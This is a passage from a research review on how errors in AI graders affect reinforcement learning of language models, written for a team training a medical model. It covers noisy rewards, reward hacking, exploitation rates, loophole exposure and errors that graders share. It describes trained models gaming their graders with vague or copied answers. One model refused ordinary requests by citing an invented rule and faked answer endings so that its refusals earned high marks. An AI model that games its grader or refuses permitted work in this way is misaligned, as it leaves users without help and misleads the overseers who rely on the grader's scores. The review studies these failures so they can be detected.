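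Two features of the set-up made the errors less harmful. First, the model saw each exercise about 33 times, and Plesner and colleagues drew new random flips each time, so the mistakes could average out. In contrast, the medical team's run of 300 steps with 32 questions per step would cover fewer than half of its 20,000 questions, each of them once. Second, Plesner's team added no errors to the formatting penalty, so a program in the wrong format always lost a quarter of a point. Even the noisiest runs therefore received some correct feedback, and part of the improvement may reflect better formatting rather than better programming.

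In other experiments, training tolerated fewer errors. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards. In one, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on a mathematics test after training with the rewards flipped on 40% of questions, close to its 75.9% without errors. But Llama 3.1 8B collapsed at 30%, where J is still 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. In another study, random flips lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model. That study used a fixed training budget, penalised movement away from the original model, and left out GRPO's usual cap on the size of each change, all of which may have made the drops larger.

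Nobody has settled which type of error a team should avoid first. Plesner and colleagues tried unequal error rates, but their method could not separate the effects of the two types. For each group, they decided independently whether to turn all passes into failures and whether to turn all failures into passes. Either change alone gave every output in the group the same reward, so the model learned nothing from that group. Rad and colleagues found an advantage for false negatives, but that result comes from one level of J, one small model and one kind of task.

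### The dispute over spurious rewards

If a reward is pure chance, J is zero and the model should learn nothing. But in 2025, Rulin Shao and colleagues reported that random rewards, which they called "spurious", had raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500, a standard mathematics test, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Rewarding answers that matched a wrong answer key seemed to work almost as well as using the right one.

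These gains mostly did not carry over to other models. According to Gupta and Joshi, Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse, and even the Qwen gains largely vanished on a competition held in 2025, after the model's release. Researchers have proposed three explanations:

- **Existing habits.** Qwen2.5-Math often solves problems by writing something like computer code. The cap on each update may strengthen whatever the model already tends to do, and for this model that habit helps.
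- **Memorised questions.** Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a new test that the model could not have memorised, only correct rewards produced stable gains.
- **General strength.** Another group calculated that the effect of the cap is too small to teach anything, and found gains from random rewards in some models outside the Qwen family.

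The evidence on memorisation weakens the original claim most, because it is a reason to distrust the test. Memorisation doesn't explain the gains in other model families, so the cause of the gains is still unresolved.

In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) challenged the finding about wrong answer keys. They checked 20 of the supposedly wrong answers by hand and found that eight were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the checking program had failed to recognise the same answer written in a different form. Zhu and Kang then had GPT-5 Pro list the valid answers to every problem and GPT-5 look for matches that the program had missed. This removed 16.4% of the data and left 12,769 problems with answers that were actually wrong.

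Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the cleaned set of wrong answers produced scores 8.5 to 10 points lower than training on correct ones. The model did no better than one rewarded only for putting an answer in the required format. With random numbers as the answer key, it ended up worse than before training. Lower error rates reduced scores less, by an average of 1.5 points when 10% of the answers were wrong. Several published methods for coping with unreliable rewards did not help when 50% were wrong.

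Zhu and Kang also tested the effect of mistakes that people had made. They checked 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset that pairs questions with database queries, and corrected errors in 372 of them. Five models were 5% to 12% less accurate when trained on the original set than when trained on the corrected set.

The rebuttal shows convincingly that wrong reference answers harm training, but it does not refute the experiments with random flips. A wrong answer key rewards the same mistake every time, whereas random flips reward different mistakes at different times. The wrong answers also came from Qwen2.5-Math-7B itself, so they were often mistakes the model already tended to make. Zhu and Kang did not assign rewards at random, so their work does not explain the original result for random rewards.

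For the team, the dispute mainly shows that a higher score after training doesn't prove the grades caused the improvement. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, as do many of the medical experiments. Gupta and Joshi recommend comparison runs with random rewards and with rewards for format alone. Neither requires calls to a grader, so the team would pay only for computing time. If the model improves as much with random rewards as with the real grades, the grades were not responsible for the gain.

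### Why a real grader's errors are not random

A grader that overlooks a missing warning in one answer will probably overlook it in similar answers, and will usually give the same verdict if it reads the same answer again. Zhu and Kang raise a related objection to experiments with random flips, which is that most checking programs in practice always give the same verdict on the same answer. Repeating a question reinforces these consistent mistakes, whereas it would average out random ones.

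GRPO compares answers to the same question, so the team needs a positive J on each question, not just on average. Suppose the grader marks every answer correctly on 80% of questions but swaps right and wrong on the other 20%, perhaps because a treatment guideline has changed. Its average J is 0.6, the same as in the experiment that flipped the grades for 20% of groups at random. But this grader is wrong about the same questions every time, so training teaches the model outdated treatments even as the model's average score rises.

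Plesner and colleagues saw the difference between random errors and a model's errors when they replaced the programming tests with model graders, which read each program and predicted whether it would pass. Qwen3 8B's best score was 0.900 with the real tests, 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter grader and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one. The small grader recognised more than 90% of correct results, yet the model trained with it did worse than the one trained with 40% of groups flipped at random, whose best score averaged 0.817. Each grader had only one run, so the exact gaps may be due to chance. With the small grader, however, the model's performance peaked early and then declined while the grader's scores kept rising, which random errors would not explain.

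GPT-4o-mini's results in medicine are also hard to explain with random errors. If its errors were random, a J of about 0.63 should have made improvement slower but still steady, yet performance on HealthBench declined after step 200.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random and consistent errors in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained two small models on arithmetic problems and added errors to an otherwise perfect checker. Random errors slowed learning but had little effect on the final result. Rejecting correct answers written in a particular format also only delayed learning, because the models learned to avoid the format. But when the checker accepted wrong answers that had a particular feature, progress stopped early or the models lost nearly all their ability, depending on the feature. This could happen even when the false positive rate started very low. The formula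 from Rad and colleagues uses the grader's error rates on the model's current outputs, and training can raise those rates as the model adapts.

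## How training finds and exploits the grader's mistakes

Training reinforces whatever the grader accepts, so a grading mistake that is rare in the team's tests can become common after a few hundred training steps. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton demonstrated this in 2022. They treated one large reward model as the ground truth, used its judgments to train smaller reward models, and then trained language models on the smaller models' scores. As training continued, those scores kept rising, while the large model's scores rose at first and then fell.

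A likely explanation is that giving better answers is the easiest way to raise the score early in training, but once the model has made the easy improvements, exploiting the scorer's mistakes becomes easier. Those scorers did not use written criteria, but later experiments show the same result with large models that check answers against a rubric. The severity of the problem depends on the grader.

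### The exploitation rate

Average reward mixes real improvement with exploitation. To separate them, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* looks only at what the model has just learned to get credit for. Every 25 steps, it collects the criteria that the training grader credits now but did not credit at the previous check. A new credit counts as wrong if all three models on the reference panel reject it. Then

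exploitation rate = weight of new credits that the whole panel rejects ÷ weight of all new credits

Suppose the small model's answer about painkillers earned credit at step 100 only for saying that the combination is safe. At step 125, the grader also gives credit for stating the maximum doses (weight 3) and for advising the patient to take ibuprofen with food (weight 2). If all three panel models find that the answer doesn't state the maximum doses, the exploitation rate is 3/5, or 60%. The paper pools this calculation over 300 test prompts in each field.

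| Training grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, almost two thirds of the new credit was wrong. The reward rose sharply in both fields, but the panel's scores for the same answers improved much less and levelled off. The true rates of wrong credit are probably higher, because a credit is counted as wrong only if every model on the panel rejects it.

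Some new credits would be wrong even without exploitation. If the untrained model truly meets 30% of criteria, as in the earlier conversion, GPT-4o-mini's errors imply that about 31% of the credits it gave in medicine and 44% in science were wrong before training. The figures for GPT-OSS-120B are 15% and 17%. Comparing these figures with the exploitation rates is rough, because they use the panel's majority verdict and count old credits as well as new ones. Still, GPT-OSS-120B's exploitation rate stayed fairly close to what its ordinary mistakes would produce, while GPT-4o-mini's rose far above it.

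Training a larger model does not solve the problem. When the researchers repeated the medical run with 14-billion and 32-billion-parameter models, the share of new credits that were wrong again started near 39% and climbed by about 25 points, even though the larger models wrote better answers according to the panel.

HealthBench provides a check that does not depend on the panel. The model trained with GPT-4o-mini as its grader lost a quarter of its HealthBench gain after step 200, while the model trained with GPT-OSS-120B kept essentially all of its gain. In both runs, the HealthBench score and the panel's score peaked within about 100 steps of each other. But the training reward was at or near its highest at the end of every run, so a developer who watched only the reward would have kept the last version of the model.

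### What the grader wrongly credits

In the four main runs, the grader wrongly gave credit 53,447 times. For each case, GPT-5.4 compared the grader's explanation with the panel's and wrote a sentence on why the grader had gone wrong. A smaller model then sorted these sentences into three groups. The painkiller examples below are illustrations.

| Mistake | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The answer meets only part of the criterion | 36.0% | It gives the maximum dose of one painkiller, and the criterion asks for both |
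| The grader credits something the answer never states | 34.6% | It warns that ibuprofen can upset the stomach, and the grader infers the advice to take it with food |
| The answer is near the point but does not make it | 29.4% | It discusses the danger of an overdose without giving a maximum dose |

The grader's most common mistake, at 32.9% of all cases, was accepting an answer with one required element when the criterion demanded two. The second most common, at 21.1%, was accepting an answer merely because it was on the right topic.

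The proportions hardly changed during training or between fields, and they were nearly the same for both graders, although GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many wrong credits as GPT-OSS-120B. Training therefore made the grader's existing kinds of mistake more frequent and did not uncover new ones. Splitting compound criteria reduces the mistakes in the first row of the table but does little about those in the other two.

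These answers are vague or incomplete, but none would look like an attempt to cheat. A model can produce more of them by writing more about the subject. Medical answers became 4.1 times as long with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and 2.8 times as long with GPT-OSS-120B.

### Why a positive J does not prevent this

GPT-4o-mini's J was about 0.6 in both fields. If a grader's errors are random, a positive J means the model still improves steadily, but more slowly. This assumes every bad output is equally likely to fool the grader. With a real grader, the chance depends on what is wrong with the output. The false positive rate is therefore an average over the bad outputs the model currently writes, and it can change as training changes those outputs.

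Suppose the small model gives three kinds of answer to a question:

| Kind of answer | Share of outputs | Grader accepts | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 40% | 90% | +1.0 |
| Plainly bad | 58% | 5% | −0.7 |
| Vague but reassuring | 2% | 95% | +1.1 |

The grader accepts 8% of the bad answers overall, so J is 0.82 and the grader looks excellent. But GRPO reinforces any kind of answer that the grader accepts more often than the group average, which is 41% here, and the vague answers get the largest advantage. As training removes the plainly bad answers, the vague ones make up more and more of the bad answers that remain. If the plainly bad ones disappear, the false positive rate rises to 95%, J falls to −0.05, and training starts replacing good answers with vague ones.

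The grader has not changed and would still get a J of 0.82 on the outputs from the original test. If it accepted only 80% of the vague answers, they would become more common at first, then less common once the average acceptance rate passed 80%. Lasting damage comes from flaws that the grader accepts at least as often as it accepts good work.

A grader that leans towards rejecting is harder to exploit. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), trained models exploited over-lenient graders, while over-strict graders only weakened the learning signal. A grader's accuracy did not predict which would happen. The experiments used a 4-billion-parameter model and one narrow family of tasks about rules that permit or forbid an action, but the results agree with what Egashira and colleagues found in arithmetic.

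### When accepted errors gain on correct answers

In that example, the grader scored vague answers slightly higher than good ones. Errors that the grader accepts can also spread when it gives every correct answer full marks.

Researchers disagree about how likely training is to exploit the grader's mistakes. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes two competing accounts. In one, training is robust to false positives, and any exploitation comes from habits the model already had. In the other, training amplifies even slight exploitation. Theory gives the first account some support. If training penalizes moving away from the original model and runs until it reaches the best balance of reward and penalty, two answers with equal rewards keep their original odds relative to each other. A model that began by writing nine correct answers for every accepted wrong one would still do so after training.

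Real training updates the model's parameters in small steps, often with little or no penalty, and all prompts share those parameters. An update that improves the answer to one question can therefore make the model more likely to answer other questions wrongly in ways the grader accepts.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, worked out when this happens. They assume a fixed grader that accepts every correct output and also some wrong ones. The outputs then fall into three groups: correct ones (G), accepted errors (H) and rejected ones (N). For each group, let s be the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters raises the logarithm of the group's probability fastest. Let h be the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. The argument runs as follows:

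1. Each step of training moves the parameters in the direction that raises the grader's acceptance rate fastest.
2. That direction is proportional to (s_G − s_N) + h(s_H − s_G). It favours correct outputs over rejected ones, with an extra pull towards accepted errors that is stronger when they are more common.
3. Accepted errors gain on correct outputs if this direction agrees with s_H − s_G, the direction that favours errors over correct outputs.

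So h grows exactly when

(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + h × |s_H − s_G|² > 0

The dot stands for a product that is positive when two directions broadly agree and negative when they oppose each other. The first term, which Moya and colleagues call leakage, measures whether learning to give correct answers instead of rejected ones also favours accepted errors over correct answers. For example, the medical model may learn to discuss more treatments, which makes some poor answers correct but increases the number of answers with a plausible wrong treatment even more. The second term is never negative and exists because accepted errors themselves earn reward.

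Suppose the leakage is −0.2 and the squared distance between the two directions is 1. When 10% of accepted outputs are wrong, the sum is −0.1 and the share of errors shrinks. When 30% are wrong, the sum is +0.1 and the share grows. The same training can therefore reduce the share of errors when it is small and increase it when it is large. As the share grows, so does the second term, which favours further growth. But the directions change during training, so the condition only describes one moment and can't predict a whole run.

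A rising share of errors does not always mean fewer correct answers, because the grader may also be accepting more outputs overall. Correct answers become rarer only when

acceptance rate × growth of h > (1 − h) × growth of the acceptance rate

If the grader accepts 60% of outputs and 10% of those are wrong, 54% of all outputs are both accepted and correct. If it later accepts 65% and 20% of those are wrong, that share falls to 52%, even though the reward has risen by five points. The team could not see this decline in its training records, because finding out how many accepted outputs are wrong requires another source of correct labels.

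### Which flaw training finds first

A grader may have dozens of weaknesses, and most will never matter in a particular run. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predicted which one a model would exploit first, using two measurements taken before training. One is how often the starting model produces a flaw, and the other is how often the grader accepts it. Together they give the flaw's *exposure*, the number of rewards it earns per step at the outset:

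exposure = outputs per step × share of outputs with the flaw × share of those that the grader accepts

The medical team's run produces 256 outputs per step. Suppose the team finds two flaws:

| Flaw | Share of outputs | Grader accepts | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cites a guideline that does not exist | 0.5% | 90% | 1.2 |
| Discusses overdose but gives no maximum dose | 3% | 40% | 3.1 |

The model is likely to learn to leave out the dose before it learns to invent a guideline, because leaving out the dose earns rewards almost three times as fast. A test of the grader alone would make the invented guideline look like the greater danger.

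Lyu and colleagues tested the idea by training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems, also with 256 outputs per step for 300 steps. Seven graders compared each output with a reference answer. The flaws involved 14 kinds of worthless answer that graders had accepted in earlier research, such as outputs with no content and bare claims to be correct.

On its own, the model wrote such answers in only 19 of 174,760 outputs. The researchers therefore first fine-tuned it on its own correct answers, replacing some with flawed ones. Each flaw made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and the researchers rotated these shares between runs, so a flaw that was rare in one run was common in another. This let them test whether frequency itself causes exploitation.

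A flaw counted as exploited once its share of wrong but accepted outputs had risen by at least five percentage points at two checks in a row. That happened in 12 of the 36 main runs.

| Prediction based on | Named the first exploited flaw |
|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 runs |
| How often the grader accepts the flaw | 6 of 12 runs |
| How often the model produces the flaw | 2 of 12 runs |

In five of the 12 runs, the first flaw exploited did not rank highest on either measure alone. Another six runs used only two flaws each, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples. Lyu and colleagues chose each pair so that predictions based on exposure and on one of the simpler measures would differ, and the prediction based on exposure was correct in all six runs.

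A grader's accuracy did not reliably predict whether the trained model would exploit it. The model exploited the more accurate of two closely related graders (97.9%, against 93.3%) in all three runs on hard problems, but exploited the less accurate grader in only one run. The more accurate grader was far more likely to accept some of the worthless answers, which rarely appeared in the outputs used to measure accuracy.

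Exposure also roughly predicted when a flaw would take off. In the main runs, a flaw took off after earning between 234 and 804 rewards, so doubling the exposure roughly halved the wait. At 3.1 rewards per step, the missing-dose flaw would take off between steps 75 and 260, probably towards the early end, because the flaw becomes more common as training reinforces it. No flaw with an initial exposure below 1.92 took off in the main runs, but the team shouldn't treat that number as a safe limit, since it comes from one small model and runs of only 300 steps.

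In several runs, a second flaw that the grader accepted more often later replaced the first. In two runs, blocking the first flaw with a fixed rule delayed the start of exploitation by only 10 and 20 steps before a different flaw took its place.

This evidence comes from crude flaws that the researchers planted, and the runs without planted flaws showed no exploitation. Newer graders also accept fewer of these flaws. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted essentially one of the 14 kinds, but it accepted that kind on 85% of problems. Qwen3.8-27B accepted no kind on more than 1.5% of problems. A specialised grader with only half a billion parameters accepted none on more than 0.4%, so size was not the deciding factor.

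Nobody has to plant flaws in medical answers, because any small model writes incomplete and vague answers from the first step. Exposure to these flaws may therefore be high from the start, which would fit the 39% exploitation rate at the first check with GPT-4o-mini. Measuring this exposure requires someone to notice omissions such as a missing dose, which takes more work than in mathematics, where a short program could recognise each flaw.

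### Why hard questions matter

In the main runs by Lyu and colleagues, the model exploited the grader only on hard problems, which the starting model solved once or twice in eight attempts. On easier problems, which it solved five to seven times in eight, even flaws with exposures as high as 9.4 did not spread. Twelve pairs of runs differed only in the set of problems. In seven of these pairs, the model exploited the grader on the hard set but not the easier one, and in no pair did it exploit the grader on the easier set alone.

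GRPO's comparison within groups can explain this. In a group of eight, if the grader accepts a share a of the outputs, each accepted output gets an advantage of

√(7(1 − a) ÷ 8a)

If a worthless answer is the only one the grader accepts, its advantage is about +2.5. If the grader also accepts five correct answers, all six get about +0.5, so the update still reinforces the worthless answer, but far less, and only as much as each correct one. Early in training, the exploitable graders accepted about a fifth of outputs on hard problems and almost two thirds on easy ones, so an accepted flawed answer got about 2.6 times as large an advantage on the hard problems.

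Training also encourages a flaw only when the grader accepts answers containing it more often than the average answer to the same question. The grader accepts answers that omit the dose 40% of the time, so training encourages the omission on questions where the grader accepts 20% of all answers and discourages it where the grader accepts 65%. This arithmetic applies to any GRPO run, but difficulty may not account for the whole difference in results between Lyu and colleagues' hard and easy problems, which also came partly from different sources.

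The questions that the medical team's small model usually fails are likely to include those about rare diseases and complicated drug interactions. The model has the most to learn on these questions, but a wrong reward also changes it the most, and a confident mistake would do the most harm.

### When a penalty moves the problem

A model can sometimes find a shortcut even when every verdict is right. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) studied models that answer questions from documents found by a search. The models were rewarded for faithfulness, meaning that the documents support the answer. A sentence copied from a document always passes this check, so copying is the easiest way to score well.

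Training Qwen3.5-9B with GRPO raised the copied share of its answers from 38.8% to 72.8% and cut their average length from 74 words to 14.

Two obvious remedies failed. The trained model wrote less when it was penalized for moving away from the original model, and it turned to other shortcuts when it was penalized for copying. Every standard method the researchers tried raised the reward, but two model graders that compared whole answers preferred none of the trained models to the untrained one.

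If a medical team rewarded a model for every sentence that a treatment guideline supports, the model could get a perfect score by pasting in a paragraph of the guideline that the patient cannot understand. A penalty for copying would stop the pasting, but it would not reward the model for explaining the guideline to the patient.

### Outputs that also deceive a stronger grader

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (March 2026) gives good reason to doubt that a stronger grader can tell real improvement from exploitation. Most of these findings rest on that assumption.

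The experiment followed Gao, Schulman and Hilton's design. GPT-OSS-120B, reasoning at length, scored about 164,000 responses to general requests on a scale from 0 to 9, and the researchers treated its scores as correct. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to reproduce these scores. Some of these graders gave a score immediately. Others also learned to copy GPT-OSS-120B's written reasoning and were then trained with GRPO. The researchers used the graders to train three small models for up to 1,200 steps, and GPT-OSS-120B scored the trained models' responses to 1,000 new requests.

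Graders that did not reason led to the outcome known since 2022. Most of the trained models eventually got the top mark of 9 from their own grader, while the marks GPT-OSS-120B gave them fell. This happened with graders of every size. A larger grader allowed a higher peak and delayed the decline, but neither a larger grader nor a penalty for moving away from the original model prevented it.

With reasoning graders of 4 and 8 billion parameters, GPT-OSS-120B's marks kept rising. The difference did not follow from how well each grader agreed with GPT-OSS-120B beforehand (100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance):

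| Training grader | Agreement with GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-OSS-120B's marks late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Falling |
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning, given rubrics | 89.7 | Falling |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning learned from GRPO alone | 86.0 | Falling |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning copied from GPT-OSS-120B | 85.9 | Rising |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning copied from GPT-OSS-120B | 89.3 | Rising |

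Longer reasoning by the grader also reduced exploitation. An 8-billion-parameter grader that wrote about 43 tokens before scoring led to worse exploitation than one that wrote about 200, and one that wrote almost 1,000 gave the best results. If the researchers had looked only at the scores, they would have concluded that a small reasoning grader solves the problem.

The marks rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then shot up. When the researchers read the outputs, they found that a new strategy had caused the jump. The version of Llama 3.1 8B trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning grader had stopped doing what users asked. It refused ordinary writing requests by citing a rule it had made up, then added text that made the answer appear to have ended and praised the refusal as correct. GPT-OSS-120B gave these refusals high marks. The researchers inspected more than 100 outputs by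 hand and found the same strategy throughout.

The grading prompt already contained rules against this kind of manipulation because the researchers had seen similar outputs in earlier trials. They rewrote the prompt several times to target the new strategy, but GPT-OSS-120B still failed to detect it, even though its developers had trained it to resist such text.

The strategy also worked on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark whose requests, grader (GPT-4.1) and grading method differ from those used in training. The benchmark compares each answer with one from a fixed opponent.

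| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained by a reasoning grader that compares pairs | 90.8% | 86.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained by a reasoning grader that scores single outputs | 89.6% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.2% | 48.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% | 55.9% |

A small model that had learned to manipulate graders ranked beside some of the strongest models of 2025. The version trained on comparisons also added invented requirements to the user's request that its own answer met and the opponent's did not. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these as part of the request. The other two trained models, both from the Qwen family, did not reach the same level on the benchmark, so training does not always lead to this outcome.

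The graders that had copied GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning may have imitated it so closely that, in learning to exploit them, the model also learned to exploit GPT-OSS-120B. But GPT-4.1 had no part in the training, so imitation cannot be the whole explanation. Strong models seem to share some weaknesses, just as the panel models agreed with one another more than with experts.

This limits what the medical team can learn from a second model's grades. Much lower marks from the second grader are still a warning, but high marks from both may mean either that the model has improved or that it has found a weakness they share. This risk applies directly to GPT-OSS-120B, one of the best candidates for the team's grader. Its exploitation rate showed no upward trend in the rubric experiments, but those ran for only about 475 steps, and the manipulation discussed here emerged later than that. A rubric with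 separate criteria may also leave less room for manipulation than one overall score, but nobody has tested that difference directly.

GPT-4.1 is no longer a leading grader, and newer models may grade these particular outputs correctly. A stronger grader should make exploits harder to find, but training will still reinforce any that the trained model finds.

Checks that do not rely on a grader's opinion can expose the problem quickly. *When the Judge Gets Played* (2026) describes an accidental case in which Qwen3-4B was trained on general-knowledge questions with GPT-4o as the grader. At around step 400, its accuracy on a separate test of factual questions, also graded by GPT-4o, jumped from about 5% to about 95%. But a search found the reference answer in only 6.7% of the responses that GPT-4o had marked correct. The model had learned a style of formatting that GPT-4o accepted as a right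 answer. Three other models and every other mix of rewards the researchers tried looked normal, so a team could use the same training setup several times before seeing the problem.

Developers still encounter grader exploitation. *MEMENTO* (2026), a project on agents that work through very long documents, reported it frequently in early experiments. Its developers now screen answers for signs of manipulation before giving any reward, and use a different grader for the final evaluation. A different grader would catch an exploit that works only on the first one, but GPT-4.1's marks for Llama 3.1 8B show how this precaution can fail. In that case, reading a handful of Llama's answers would have been enough to see that it was refusing to do the task.

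## How a grader's errors pass into the trained model and its successors

A model trained on a grader's scores may learn the grader's mistakes as facts, and a second grader that makes the same mistakes won't detect them. If the trained model later grades another model's outputs or writes its training data, that model can learn the mistakes too.

### Learning an outdated guideline

Suppose doctors used to treat a condition with drug A, and a new guideline recommends drug B instead. The grader's knowledge predates the change, but the small model has seen newer text and recommends B in 70% of its answers. If the grader accepts 95% of the answers that recommend A and 10% of those that recommend B, it accepts 35.5% overall. Answers recommending A get an average advantage of +1.24, and those recommending B get −0.53. Training therefore moves the small model towards A, so its advice gets worse while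 its average reward climbs from 0.355 towards 0.95.

These answers can be concise and specific, so a reader who doesn't know the new guideline has no reason to suspect them. Asking the grader the same question in several ways wouldn't help either, because this only reveals contradictions, and *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that internally consistent shared errors don't produce any. To find the errors, someone has to compare the answers with the current guideline.

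A grader's style preferences, such as favoring long lists of cautions, can pass to the trained model in the same way. A related grader may then overrate the trained model because it favors the same style.

### Preference leakage

In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much a grader favours a model trained on data the grader generated. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each wrote answers to 30,000 prompts. The researchers fine-tuned separate copies of Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-14B on each set of answers, then had the three large models compare the copies on two benchmarks.

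Their score compares a copy's win rate under its own teacher with its win rate under another grader:

leakage = (win rate under its teacher − average of the two win rates) ÷ average of the two win rates

For example, if the copy trained on GPT-4o's answers wins 60% of comparisons when GPT-4o grades and 40% when Gemini does, its leakage is (60 − 50) ÷ 50, or 20%. Each published score is the average for the two copies in a pair.

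| Pair of teachers and graders | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The measure detects only differences between two graders, so GPT-4o and Llama could share a bias despite their near-zero scores.

A model picks up more of a teacher's preferences by copying its answers than by training on its verdicts. Leakage fell from 23.6% to 5.2% when GPT-4o and Gemini only chose between pairs of answers and Mistral-7B trained on their choices with DPO. This experiment is the closest to the medical team's plan, but Li and colleagues did not test GRPO, which requires many more verdicts.

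Switching to another model from the same company reduces the problem but may not remove it. Leakage was 8.9% when the graders came from the same series as the teachers (GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro), and 2.8% when they came from an older one. Much of the leakage came from surface features. In a separate test, leakage between the GPT and Gemini pair fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when another model rewrote the answers to remove their distinctive style, and to 9.8% when their formatting was removed. The graders could not reliably recognise answers from the models they had taught, so asking a grader whether it has a connection to an answer does not protect against leakage.

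These graders date from 2024, but newer ones still favour their own answers. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from practising doctors and then rank all eight answers to each question. To separate bias from quality, the researchers compared the rank a model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the others did, by 1.22 places on average. The bias appeared with and without a rubric, and revealing which model had written each answer reduced it by only about a tenth of a place. The bias was about half as large in simulated consultations.

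*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that graders favored their own outputs even when the criteria were fully objective. In the worst case, GPT-5 was 20 times more likely to overestimate its own outputs than those of unrelated models. A committee of graders from five model families reduced the bias. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found no such bias when graders followed a rubric. GPT-5.6 Luna scored Claude Sonnet 5's answers slightly above its own (0.886 against 0.874). However, that test used only one model from each family, and the paper doesn't rule out the bias in general.

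### Why a second grader may miss the same error

Using an unrelated grader for the final evaluation avoids the most obvious favouritism, but models from different companies also make many of the same mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measured how much more often two models give the same answer than their accuracy alone would produce. The measure has the same form as Cohen's kappa but uses the probabilities that the models assign to each answer.

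Nine models then graded written answers from 39 models to difficult exam questions, without an answer key. Every grader gave higher scores to models that resembled it, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. Some of that correlation reflects real ability, because accurate models resemble one another in giving the right answers. Controlling for accuracy lowered the correlation to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the grader. For example, Qwen2.5-72B rated Qwen2.5-7B 71% correct and Llama 3.1 70B 67% correct, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). These correlations don't prove that similarity causes the higher scores.

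Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that models from different developers made more similar mistakes the more capable they were. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports the same trend. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. If this trend continues, replacing both graders with stronger models would mean fewer mistakes, but the graders would share a larger proportion of them.

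Recent models also share errors when they grade against rubrics. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* looked at the criteria on which Jev, a specialised scoring model, was most confidently wrong. GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected if their errors had been independent. The same companies' more expensive models made those errors too.

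Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, worked out how much a panel loses to shared mistakes:

effective number of votes = number of graders ÷ (1 + (number of graders − 1) × average correlation of their errors)

Kohli had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine graders were equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, and when they were unanimous, they were right only 91% of the time. The best single grader matched or beat the panel on all three datasets.

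At the same correlation, a panel of three would be equivalent to about 1.7 independent votes, and a panel of five to about two. The correlation may differ for medical criteria, and some of the nine models are now old.

Differences between models may also help during training. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on labels from smaller ones and found that the larger model gained more when the two made different mistakes. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, but only −0.35 after they controlled for accuracy. The medical team's grader is larger than the model being trained, so the result may not carry over, but it is another reason to prefer a grader from a different family.

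### When a trained model grades the next one

The medical team could have its finished model grade the next version at almost no cost. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) popularized this idea. As *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes it, the same model writes and grades the responses, so training changes how it does both.

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Why Self-Rewarding Works* that the influence of a poor starting model can fade exponentially over successive rounds. The proof concerns the model's confidence rather than its accuracy, so it doesn't show that early mistakes disappear. In their analysis, the reward for a response is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to it. An update fails if the model gives its most probable answer a probability of 50% or less, whether or not that answer is right.

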